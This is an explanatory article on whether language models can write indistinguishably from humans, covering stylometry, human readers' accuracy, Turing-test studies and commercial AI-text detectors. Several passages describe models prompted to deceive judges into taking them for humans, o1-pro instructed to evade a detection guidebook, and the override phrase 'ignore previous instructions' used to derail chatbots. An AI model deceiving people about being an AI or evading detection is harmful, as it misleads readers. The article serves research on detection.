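# Whether language models can be trained to write indistinguishably from humans, and how well they perceive their own style

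## What it means to write indistinguishably from a human

Large language models write fluent and almost always grammatical prose, yet readers and classification programs can often tell it from prose by people, because the models use some words and constructions much more often than people do and others much less. Whether further training can remove that difference is partly an engineering question and partly a question about perception. A writer normally has to notice a habit before dropping it, and it is unclear how much language models notice about their own writing.

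### How a model produces text

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was" as an example. The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, presumably high for "George" and low for "a" or "the". A separate step, sampling, draws one token according to those probabilities. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the process, so an essay takes a thousand or more draws.

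The temperature setting controls how randomly a model picks each token. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) explain in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* that at a temperature of 1 the model picks tokens according to its own probabilities, while at 0 it always picks the most likely token, so the same input always gives the same output. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results, so three candidates at 60, 30 and 10 per cent end up at about 78, 20 and 2. Low temperatures therefore exaggerate whatever the model already tends to write.

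The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the model only to predict the next token in an enormous body of existing text, which produces a base model. Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, continues Lambert's sentence with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush" and then goes on to executive orders, plant breeders' rights and a note on the calendar for 2009. This could pass for part of a web page, but it is a poor answer because nothing in the training so far has favoured answers.

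Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, completes the same sentence with Bush's name, gives the dates of his two terms, and stops. Lambert divides post-training into three methods. In instruction fine-tuning, developers train the model to predict example answers token by token. In preference training, they record which answers people prefer, typically train a second program, called a reward model, to reproduce those preferences, and adjust the assistant until its answers score well. Lambert describes this stage as largely a matter of style. The third method rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. One difference between the first two methods matters for style. Instruction fine-tuning corrects each token separately, while preference training scores the whole answer without identifying which words affected the score.

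Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a chosen set of texts, which can be as narrow as one novelist's books.

### Style as a set of rates

Herrmann, van Dalen-Oskam and Schöch (2015), in *Revisiting Style, a Key Concept in Literary Studies*, review the main definitions of style, including style as the outcome of choices between near-synonyms, and settle on an "ensemble of formal features" that a researcher can count or describe. Crystal, in *Style*, quotes a more technical definition by the linguist Nils Erik Enkvist, that a text's style is "the aggregate of the contextual probabilities of its linguistic terms". This is close to a literal description of what a language model computes. At a given point in a text, the model assigns one probability to "on" and another to "upon", and over thousands of pages those probabilities determine how often it uses each word.

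How often a writer uses common words can identify them. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison both wrote essays for *The Federalist*, published anonymously in 1787–88, and historians disputed who had written twelve of them. The two men's sentences average almost the same length, 34.55 and 34.59 words, but *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (Mosteller and Wallace, 1963) found that Hamilton used "upon" about three times in every thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand. Mosteller and Wallace combined the rates of many such words and attributed all twelve essays to Madison. They distrusted words like "war", whose rate depends more on the topic than on the author.

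The same counting works on language models. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave several models roughly the first 500 words of thousands of human texts, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the results with what the human author had written next. GPT-4o, a post-trained model from OpenAI, used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility") at 5.3 times the human rate and the word "tapestry" at 155 times. It also underused some constructions, such as the passive voice without a named agent, which appeared at about half the human rate. The base models in the comparison stayed much closer to human rates, which suggests that these habits come from post-training.

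A model could use a construction exactly as often as humans do and still put it in the wrong places, so a count does not settle whether a particular use is a fault. In *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "tic" for a recurrent expression that is only weakly related to what the passage needs, and they point out that technical terms have to recur. *Not X, but When* (2026) applies a similar test to sentences of the form "not X, but Y" in Mandarin. "The meeting is not on Tuesday but on Wednesday" corrects a belief that someone may hold. The same form serves no purpose when nobody would have supposed X in the first place.

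### Judge, amount of text and comparison

Whether a model's writing is indistinguishable from a human's can depend on who is judging, how much text the judge has, and what the judge compares it with, so a claim that it is indistinguishable is incomplete without all three.

The oldest form of the test uses ordinary readers. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) gave untrained readers five passages and minimal instructions, and asked them to rate each on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". Such readers are easy to fool, as dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports. Practised readers can do far better. In Iyyer's *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), the majority vote of five frequent users of language models was wrong about only one of 300 non-fiction articles. The genres differ,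 so practice alone may not explain the gap between the two results, but the claim that "people" cannot tell is too broad.

A program can detect differences in style that expert readers often miss. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU study shows large language models have distinctive styles* reports that researchers trying to tell which of two models had written a text were right 60 to 70 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Their classifier, choosing among five models, was right 97 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 20. These tests compared models only with each other and included no human texts.

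The amount of text matters because most words are rare. Mosteller and Wallace found that the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events, fits Hamilton's use of "upon" fairly well. Hamilton used the word about three times per thousand words, so a 200-word passage by him should contain 0.6 of them on average. The chance that it contains none is $e^{-0.6}$, or 55 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for Madison. The absence of "upon" in 200 words is therefore only weak evidence about which of them wrote the passage. In 2,000 words, the chance of finding none falls to about a quarter of one per cent for Hamilton but only to about 72 per cent for Madison, so its absence is strong evidence for Madison over Hamilton. Many short texts from the same source can serve in place of a long one, because differences that are weak in a single text can accumulate over many independent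 samples, as *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (Ponde, Das and colleagues, 2026) notes.

One possible standard is the writing of people in general. This is demanding because a model would have to match how much writers vary as well as their average. A model that used every feature at the average human rate in every text would resemble no actual person. Individuals have strong habits of their own, which linguists call an idiolect, and an article in Scientific American describes each language model as having one too. Having an idiolect is normal for a person, but a model's idiolect appears in the work of millions of supposed authors.

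Matching human writing in a single genre is a narrower standard. Reinhart and colleagues observe that many of the words GPT-4o overuses would seem normal in fiction but strange in a newspaper or an academic article. A model can therefore blend in with one kind of writing and stand out in another while using the same vocabulary.

The narrowest standard is writing like one particular person. Ponde and colleagues use it when they ask whether repeated paraphrasing can bring a model's answers closer to an individual's style. But even one person's style varies within a text. Milička and colleagues split human texts in two and found that the second parts were, on average, more informational and less conversational than the first. They therefore measure how far a model departs from the original author in units of the variation between the two parts. Without this baseline, a researcher could mistake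 normal change within a text for a failure of imitation.

None of these standards concerns quality. Crystal separates descriptive statements about style ("Shakespeare's style") from evaluative ones ("affected style"), and statements about human-likeness are descriptive. For example, *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) instructs an automated judge to compare a model's reply with one person's past replies, including that person's misspellings, profanity and level of effort, and to give no credit for polish unless the person's own writing is polished.

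Writing like a human is also different from writing well. CNN Indonesia's *Studi* (2026) reports that participants found short stories by AI more engaging than human ones, but valued a story more if they believed a person had written it. Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid* says that base models, whose rates are closest to the human ones, can produce great writing but are far from reliable at it.

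### Whether a model has to notice its habits

To stop writing like a machine deliberately, a model needs some idea of what it does too often. Most of the evidence for that is out of its reach. This self-perception problem arises because a habit is a rate over many texts, and a model usually has only one conversation as its input. For example, "tapestry" appeared in 23 per cent of the GPT-4o texts that Reinhart and colleagues collected, but the word may appear only once in any one of those texts, correctly used, with nothing there to show that it is overused. A human author can reread ten old essays or hear about the habit from an editor, whereas a model starts each new conversation from the same weights.

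Models have some ability to recognise their own prose. In an experiment from *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), a model was shown finished texts and asked whether it had written them. It gave a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 for its own texts and close to zero for human ones. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that post-trained models are also more certain of the next token when the preceding text is their own, as measured by entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens. But recognising a finished text as one's own is a different ability from noticing a habit while writing, just as a person can recognise his voice on a recording without knowing that he says "actually" in every other sentence. A writer may have both abilities and still be unable to change the habit.

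There is a serious reason to think that training can change a model's style even if the model can't perceive it. When developers fine-tune a model on human text, the procedure compares the model's prediction at each position with the token the human author used, and shifts the weights to make that token more probable. If "tapestry" is rare in the human texts, its probability falls. No step requires the model to represent the fact that it overused the word, just as a base model didn't have to study human habits before acquiring them in its original training.

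Some results fit the view that fine-tuning can teach a model a style that instructions fail to convey. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), fine-tuning on social media posts brought models closer to human writers on almost every linguistic feature measured, though some differences remained. The University of Michigan interview *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) compares fine-tuning with prompting, which gives the model instructions and a few samples without changing its weights. Readers with training in creative writing usually preferred the human text to the prompted imitation. After the model was fine-tuned on an author's books, at an average cost of about $81, such readers often preferred its text for both style match and quality. Preference is a different measure from indistinguishability, but the gap between the two methods is consistent with this view.

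The argument is weaker when the correction does not come directly from human text. In much of post-training, a reward model or another language model scores the answers, so the judge's perception of style matters. *Not X, but When* tested such judges on answers that differed only by small edits. Several reward models favoured the "not X, but Y" construction even between versions of equal general quality, and a language model acting as judge favoured it even where the context gave no reason for it. Training a model against that judge would not discourage the construction and could reinforce it.

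## How well human readers tell machine writing from human writing

Most people do little better than guessing when they try to tell machine writing from human writing, while a small minority are right nearly every time.

### Ordinary readers

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed thirty studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to identify AI-generated text, images or voices. Accuracy mostly clustered around 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing when half the samples are human. Text was the hardest of the three. Only two of the 24 estimates of accuracy on text exceeded 50 per cent by more than the statistical uncertainty. One came from 576 Hungarian adults, who correctly identified the author of stories in their own language 66 per cent of the time. The other came from 21 women who chatted with a partner by text. Their accuracy was 85 per cent when they knew in advance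 that the partner might be a chatbot and 52 per cent when they did not.

The review is better evidence about average readers than about the best ones, because Ramos calculates uncertainty from the number of people in a study and ignores how many texts each person judged. In one study, two people who rate applications to a physical therapy programme identified AI-generated personal statements with 97 and 99 per cent accuracy. For a sample of two, Ramos's method gives a range of roughly 33 to 100 per cent, so their near-perfect scores do not count as better than guessing.

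Tests with newer models have been less formal. In March 2026, a New York Times quiz put short passages by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 alongside passages by writers including Cormac McCarthy, Ursula K. Le Guin and Hilary Mantel. SmarterX reports that readers struggled to tell them apart consistently, and that the writer Ben Mauk objected to judging literature by isolated paragraphs. In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Read calls the quiz "deeply defective" but still thinks most people would have trouble identifying well-prompted AI writing. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence used complete stories of about 350 words, some by award-winning authors and some by AI. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that his readers could not reliably tell which were which.

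An online test by the company Dejan gives a better idea of how much readers vary. *Readers spot AI writing 64% of the time* reports that visitors gave 1,636 answers in the first two days and got 64 per cent right. They completed 142 rounds of ten questions each. Guessing produces a perfect round once in 1,024 on average, so about 0.14 would be expected by chance. There were 18, far too many to be luck. People who choose to take such a test are not a representative sample of the public, so the 64 per cent is weak evidence about readers in general.

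### The early results

The idea that readers can only guess whether a machine wrote a text predates the chatbot style. In 2021, *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* reported on 780 American crowd workers who judged stories, local news articles and recipes, most of them little more than 100 words long. The workers were right 57.9 per cent of the time when the machine texts came from GPT-2 and 49.9 per cent with its successor, GPT-3. About two thirds of the guesses in the GPT-3 tests were "human". Workers often gave contradictory reasons, and some took spelling errors or a formal tone as proof of a machine while others took them as proof of a person. Three kinds of brief training, tried on another 1,170 workers, raised accuracy to 55 per cent at most.

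Both models were base models, and the researchers had them continue from three samples of human writing. The workers therefore saw few of the telltale habits that post-training later gave to assistants. The result shows that short passages from a good base model could pass as human writing in 2021, but it is weak evidence about whether people can recognise a modern assistant's writing.

Porter and Machery (2024) found that readers identified the origin of poems correctly only 46.6 per cent of the time, and rated the AI poems above the human ones for rhythm and beauty. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon reviews, cites this result alongside six experiments in which 4,600 people judged the origin of short self-descriptions with 50 to 52 per cent accuracy. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so a score reliably below that means that readers respond to a real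 difference between the texts but draw the wrong conclusion from it, perhaps by taking the qualities they enjoy as signs of a human poet.

### Readers who write with chatbots

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer paid nine people to judge non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Each batch held 30 articles from American publications and 30 that a model had written from the same titles and subtitles. In the first batch, where the model was GPT-4o, the four people who never used chatbots for writing flagged 57 per cent of the AI articles and about 52 per cent of the human ones as AI-written. They could barely tell the two apart, yet they rated their confidence 4 out of 5. The other five, who often used chatbots for writing or editing, flagged 93 per cent of the AI articles and about 3 per cent of the human ones.

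The researchers found the first of these skilled readers in a trial with five people of mixed backgrounds, and then looked for four more people who used chatbots in the same way. All four did about as well, without any training or feedback, so the first was probably not an exception. Five people are still too few to show how common the skill is among heavy users.

As the opening section mentioned, the majority vote of these five was wrong about one article in 300. Individually they were less impressive, with an average accuracy of about 91 per cent over all five batches. Voting explains most of the gap. If each of five judges is right with probability 0.9, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

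$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.9)^k(0.1)^{5-k}\approx 0.991.$$

Treating the readers' judgements as independent is a strong assumption, but the readers did look for different things. Only one remarked on how often the articles used the names Emily or Sarah, at least one of which appeared in 63 per cent of the GPT-4o articles and 70 per cent of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another concentrated on whether the quotations sounded like people talking, and a third on whether the details in an article served a purpose.

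Readers cited word choice most often, in 53 per cent of all explanations, followed by sentence structure in 36 per cent. They mentioned words like "crucial" and "testament", lists of exactly three items, and sentences of the "it's not just this, it's this" kind. The four inexperienced readers looked at vocabulary too, but they took any fancy or uncommon word as a sign of a machine, whereas the skilled readers knew which words the models overused. The inexperienced readers also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the opposite is true.

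Iyyer and his colleagues then paraphrased a new set of GPT-4o articles to try to hide the models' habits. The majority vote was still right about all 60 texts in the batch. The skilled readers mentioned typical AI vocabulary in 88 per cent of their correct explanations for the paraphrased articles, compared with 70 per cent for the unparaphrased ones, so paraphrasing seems to have added more of that vocabulary.

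For a harder test, the researchers paid the skilled readers to list the clues they used, and compiled the lists into a guidebook. They gave it to o1-pro, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and told the model to write articles that would escape a reader who followed the guidebook. Four of the five readers still caught between 87 and 100 per cent of these articles, and the majority vote again made no errors. However, the readers were less confident, and one of them wrongly flagged 23 per cent of the human articles in this batch. The fifth reader caught none of the AI articles, because this reader had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used plenty of both.

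### Passing as a person in a short chat

Alan Turing proposed a test in 1950 in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to decide which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this test with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each of 1,023 games, a participant chatted for up to five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time. Random guessing would identify the human half the time.

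When told to play a particular character, GPT-4.5 convinced the judge that it was the human in 73 per cent of its games, and a post-trained version of Llama 3.1 405B did so in 56 per cent. With only a basic instruction to seem human, GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent of its games and Llama won 38 per cent. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23 per cent.

GPT-4.5 deceived the judges in 73 per cent of its games, but it was not strictly indistinguishable from a human, because an indistinguishable machine would deceive them in only about half. A judge who reversed every verdict on GPT-4.5 would have been right 73 per cent of the time, so its messages differed from human ones in some way that the judges responded to and misread.

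The character was a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old. The prompt told the model never to end a sentence with a full stop, to leave out apostrophes, to keep most replies under five words and not to show wide knowledge. This replaces much of what makes an assistant recognisable and leaves the judge very little to read. The median game ran to eight messages, which at five words each is 40 words, and only some of those came from the model. That is too few for most stylistic habits to show. An essay or a story gives a reader hundreds or thousands of words, and a writer cannot sustain an argument for that long in the short replies this character used.

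Judges in a chat have an advantage over readers because they can ask questions. Most used the chance for small talk, but judges were most accurate when they said something bizarre to see what would happen, or tried a standard trick for derailing a chatbot, such as telling it to ignore its previous instructions.

People also mistake other people for machines. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes an earlier version of the test, in which judges talked to only one partner per conversation. The judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time and recognised actual humans only 67 per cent of the time.

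### What readers believe about the author

Outside an experiment, readers usually have some belief about who wrote a text, and that belief affects what they think of it. Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) had GPT-4 retell the incident in thirty of those styles and asked 556 people whether Queneau's or GPT-4's version fitted each style better.

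People chose GPT-4's version 55.3 per cent of the time without labels and 47.8 per cent with correct labels. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that GPT-4's text appeared under Queneau's name, people chose it 61.5 per cent of the time, 13.7 percentage points more than with correct labels. Queneau's reputation may explain some of this difference, because the label named him. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with plain "human-authored" and "AI-authored" labels and found a similar bias, but only with language models as judges. Language models were also more biased than people in the main experiment, where thirteen of them chose GPT-4's version 29.8 per cent of the time with correct labels and 64.1 per cent with swapped ones.

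PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes sixteen experiments with 27,491 participants. They are better evidence that the word "AI" is enough to lower a rating. In the first five, people read ChatGPT's poems and stories and rated them lower if they believed a machine had written them. The researchers varied the genre, narrator and emotional tone, and also presented the work as a collaboration between a person and an AI. Justin Berg, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* that "nothing reliably reduced the bias".

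Much of the press coverage of AI fiction in 2026, including Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026), draws on an experiment by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg at Villanova University. In the first study of *Bot or not*, 1,498 adults read a story by a person or by ChatGPT, with a label that was true for some and false for others. They rated the ChatGPT stories higher, but they also rated stories higher when they believed a person had written them. The experiment used only six stories, as Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports, so the preference for ChatGPT may partly reflect which human stories were chosen. The effect of the label doesn't have this weakness, because it compares ratings of the same stories under different labels.

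These biases make it harder to judge authorship from quality. Haverals and Martin found that judges praised a feature under one label and criticised it under the other. A reader who already suspects machine authorship can therefore find support for the suspicion in almost any text.

### The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize

In May 2026 the literary magazine *Granta* published the five regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Readers on social media soon claimed that the Caribbean winner, "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, read like AI writing. Kejera (2026) recounts in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* that the commercial detector Pangram examined every winning story since 2012 and reported at least some AI use in Nazir's story and in stories by two other writers.

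The Commonwealth Foundation, which awards the prize, reviewed the regional winners' drafts, notes, outlines and timestamped files, and concluded that none of the winners had used AI to create their stories. It cleared Nazir and named him the overall winner from 7,806 entries, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026). *Granta* ended its partnership with the prize during the dispute.

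The accusation rested on the finished text, and the Foundation answered it with evidence of how Nazir had written the story. Style alone is a poor basis for such a charge, even for a skilled reader. The five skilled readers in the experiment by Iyyer and his colleagues wrongly flagged between 1.3 and 12 per cent of human articles when they worked alone. At the lowest rate, a reader of 7,806 stories by people would wrongly accuse about a hundred writers. The readers often made this mistake because a human author had used a word like "delve" or "crucial". They were reading professional American journalism, so their error rates may not hold for literary prose from Trinidad.

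Kejera objects that detectors are unreliable and biased against people whose English is "non-standard". The same argument came up again in the autumn, when *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had classified nearly all of "The Blue Fighter", the story that won the Caine Prize for African Writing, as AI-generated. The prize's organisers interviewed the story's Zimbabwean author, Simbarashe Kundizeza, analysed the metadata of his drafts and cleared him too. The case led some people to ask whether such accusations unfairly target Black authors (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*).

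### What skilled readers have in common

Knowing a subject well is not enough to recognise machine writing about it. In the studies that Ramos reviewed, experienced oral surgeons read whole manuscripts in their own field, about 2,500 words each, and correctly identified whether the author was human or machine only 54 per cent of the time. University lecturers recognised 57 per cent of AI-generated academic excerpts. The readers who did so well in the experiment with news and magazine articles had less text and no special knowledge of the topics, but they had long experience of reading and correcting chatbots' writing, which had taught them which words and constructions chatbots overuse.

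That experience seems less useful when the model is playing a character in a chat. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, found that people who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at spotting the machine. But in the 2025 test, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots had a consistent effect. This makes sense if experienced readers rely on their knowledge of the assistant's ordinary prose, since the character prompt suppresses most of it.

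Attention probably matters as well. Accuracy in the Dejan test rose with reading time, from 55 to 75 per cent, although people who are good at the task may enjoy it more and so spend longer on it. The chat partners who knew they might be talking to a machine also did much better than those who did not, but that experiment was very small.

Some readers may notice differences they cannot explain. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned about half of them that a detector would check the result. Another 251 people, who did not know that all the writers had used AI, compared pairs of these pieces and chose the warned writer's as the human one 54 per cent of the time. None of the features Tabach measured, such as sentence structure and variety of vocabulary, differed between the groups. But the 1,999 comparisons all used the same 21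 pieces, so two or three unusually natural ones by warned writers could have produced the whole effect.

Skilled readers' knowledge also goes out of date. One of the five readers in the experiment by Iyyer and his colleagues relied heavily on typical AI words but had never used Claude. When the AI articles came from Claude instead of GPT-4o, this reader detected 80 per cent of them, down from 97 per cent, and wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the human articles, up from zero. The Economist's *How to spot AI writing* (2026) found that current models have largely replaced "delve" and "tapestry" with words like "significant" and "increasingly", and that ChatGPT now uses fewer em-dashes than the human writers in the comparison. Someone who still relies on the signs they learned in 2024 would miss much of what these models write and would suspect people who often use dashes.

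## How well classifiers tell them apart, and why more text helps

Programs recognise a chatbot's ordinary prose far more reliably than most readers do. The best commercial detectors make almost no mistakes on all but very short passages, if nobody has tried to disguise the text. They add up many small differences in frequency, most of which would prove nothing alone, so they are more accurate when they have more text.

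### From text to verdict

A detector first turns the text into numbers, for example by counting short sequences of words, characters and parts of speech, as McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) did in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*. Replacing each word with its part of speech turns both "the old house" and "a new law" into article, adjective, noun, which removes most of the topic and keeps some of the style.

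Another way is to use an embedding, a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from the whole text so that similar texts get similar numbers. An embedding can capture differences that no researcher thought to count, but it is hard to say what any one number measures.

The developer then needs a rule for combining the numbers into a score. A training program usually derives this rule from thousands of texts whose origin is known. In the simplest rule, each feature has a weight, positive if the feature is more common in machine text and negative if it is more common in human text, and the score is the weighted sum.

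Some detectors need no labelled examples. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) describes one called DetectGPT, which makes slightly altered copies of a text and compares the probabilities a language model assigns to the copies and the original. Altering a model's own text tends to make it less probable, because the text was already made up of probable words. Altering human text changes its probability less consistently.

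The detector labels a text as machine-written if its score reaches a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate, the share of human texts that the detector wrongly flags, but it also lowers the true-positive rate, the share of machine texts it catches. A university that might expel a student over the result needs a high threshold, while a website filtering out fake reviews could accept a lower one.

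### How often commercial detectors are wrong

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) audited three commercial detectors and one open-source detector on writing ranging from novels to restaurant reviews. Pangram, one of the commercial detectors, had error rates near zero on medium and long passages and generally below 1 per cent on short ones, according to the news site The Decoder. A 2025 brief on the audit from BFI, at the University of Chicago, reports that the open-source detector mislabelled up to 78 per cent of human text. Detectors therefore vary too widely for a general claim about their reliability to mean much. All three commercial detectors were less accurate on passages of under 50 words, according to the business school Chicago Booth.

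The research group Epoch AI ran another test in 2026 on Pangram and its competitors GPTZero and Originality.ai. The Decoder reports that the test used 495 human passages by 99 authors, all from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of these as AI-written, while Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8 per cent. When a model wrote from a plain prompt, no detector missed more than 0.7 per cent of its passages. The detectors did much worse when the model imitated a particular author.

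A detector that raises no false alarms on 495 passages may still have a false-positive rate above zero. If its true rate were 0.6 per cent, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of producing that result.

Small error rates can also add up when a detector checks a long document piece by piece. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *How do we know if writing is AI?*, ran Pangram on 300-word windows of economics papers. Pangram flagged at least one window in almost half of the papers from a large preprint server and in roughly a quarter of National Bureau of Economic Research working papers. With independent errors and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent per window, a human-written paper with forty windows would have about a 4 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. However, Pangram flagged almost none of the papers from 2022, so false alarms probably explain very little of the increase in flagged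 papers since then.

### What gives the models away

Fairly crude features are enough to recognise machine text. McGovern and colleagues fed their counts to a standard classifier and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of machine texts it caught with the share of texts it flagged that were in fact machine-written. It scored between 94.7 and 98.7 out of 100 on four public collections of human and machine text. The best neural detectors with published F1 scores on these collections had scored between 96.9 and 99.9.

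The classifier did about as well on kinds of writing missing from its training data, but it caught significantly fewer texts by models missing from that data. Each family of models has its own habits, and The Economist's comparison showed that these also change between versions, so a detector goes out of date, as a skilled reader's knowledge does. The differences between model and human writing may also be shrinking. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model's word distribution is 19 per cent closer to that of human articles than the previous version's, though still measurably different.

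Being closer to human writing on average does not necessarily make a model harder to detect. McGovern and colleagues compared small Llama 2 base models with versions trained for chat. The chat versions used parts of speech at rates slightly closer to human ones but were easier to detect. A classifier can detect a model from only some features that differ consistently, however closely the rest match. Reinhart and colleagues measured finer grammatical features and found the base models closer to human writers, so which model is closer depends on which features researchers measure.

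Word choice carries much of the information that classifiers use. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) built the five-model classifier mentioned in the opening section by fine-tuning an embedding network on 10,000 responses from each model. To find out what the classifier relied on, they altered the responses in various ways and trained a new classifier each time.

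| Change to the responses | Accuracy (guessing gives 20%) |
|---|---|
| No change | 97.1% |
| Removing punctuation and formatting | 95.1% |
| Also putting the words in random order | 88.9% |
| Putting the letters in random order instead | 39.1% |
| Keeping only the formatting | 73.1% |
| Paraphrasing by another model | 91.4% |
| Translating into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarising in one paragraph | 58.1% |

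Shuffling the words destroys the grammar and the argument, but the classifier was still right about nearly nine responses in ten. A detector can work almost as well on gibberish, so its score doesn't measure quality. Nor does the score predict how a person would judge the text. For example, Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four models, which a program can easily measure but a reader would probably never notice.

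Paraphrasing and translation replace most of the words, so the classifiers that still worked must have relied partly on content. ChatGPT, for example, tended to give more detail and background than Claude. Sun and colleagues trained these classifiers on rewritten text, so their results show that information about the source survives rewriting, but not that an existing detector would find it. When a program paraphrased the texts in one of McGovern's tests, the F1 score of the count-based classifier fell from 99.2 to 76.1.

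Unlike Sun and colleagues, Smith et al. (2025) included human texts in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs*. They found it "relatively straightforward" both to distinguish human from model-written text and to identify which model wrote a text.

Human writers also change their style more from one kind of writing to another than language models do. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, compared 50 student essays and 50 Wikipedia entries with 200 texts by ChatGPT-3.5 on the same topics. They measured the rates of 27 common function words, such as "the", "of" and "not", and looked for the combinations that varied most across the texts. The students' essays differed clearly from the Wikipedia entries. With one set of prompts, ChatGPT's essays and encyclopedia entries were indistinguishable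 on the combination that varied most. With another set, they differed more clearly, but still less than the human texts did.

ChatGPT used fewer function words than people, except for "and", which it often used to join phrases. Of its 50 most common words, 18 were content words like "ethical" and "challenges", compared with two in the human texts. The model was from 2023, and changing the prompt made a visible difference, so the gap may be a different size for current models.

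O'Sullivan (2025), in *Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing*, applied a similar method to fiction. The human stories came from a set of 250 by online workers, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 70b had written theirs from the same two prompts. He measured the distance between stories with Burrows' Delta, a standard tool in studies of authorship. For each of the 100 most frequent words, one calculates how many standard deviations a story's rate lies above or below the average for all the stories. If this number is $z_i(A)$ for word $i$ in story $A$, the distance between two stories is

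$$\Delta(A,B)=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|z_i(A)-z_i(B)\right|.$$

Each model's stories formed a tight cluster, and GPT-4's was tighter than GPT-3.5's. The human stories were much more spread out, and a few GPT-3.5 stories fell among them. O'Sullivan read these patterns from diagrams and did not calculate an error rate.

The tight clusters are weaker evidence of uniformity than they seem, because each model counts as one author and the human stories came from many. A fairer comparison would use dozens of stories by the same person. Dentella and colleagues also had many human authors and only one model, but they found, to their surprise, that ChatGPT's essays varied about as much as the students' essays did. The two studies agree that the models' texts differ from the human ones, but disagree about how much the models' texts vary.

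### A limit that applies to every detector

The smaller the difference between human and machine text, the less well even the best possible detector can tell them apart. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) calculated this limit for a given difference in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*

They measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the detector's true-positive rate against its false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random machine text gets a higher score than a random human one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Unlike a false-positive rate, AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold.

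They measured the difference between the two kinds of text by total variation distance, or TV. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. The event can be anything about a text, such as containing the word "tapestry" or getting a high score from a certain detector. Being flagged is also an event, so a detector's true-positive rate (TPR) can exceed its false-positive rate (FPR) by at most TV:

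$$\text{TPR}\le\min(\text{FPR}+\text{TV},\,1).$$

The area under the highest curve that this allows gives the bound:

$$\text{AUROC}\le\int_0^1\min(x+\text{TV},1)\,dx=\frac{1}{2}+\text{TV}-\frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}.$$

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595, which is barely better than guessing. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it could catch at most 11 per cent of machine texts. Catching 90 per cent at the same false-positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

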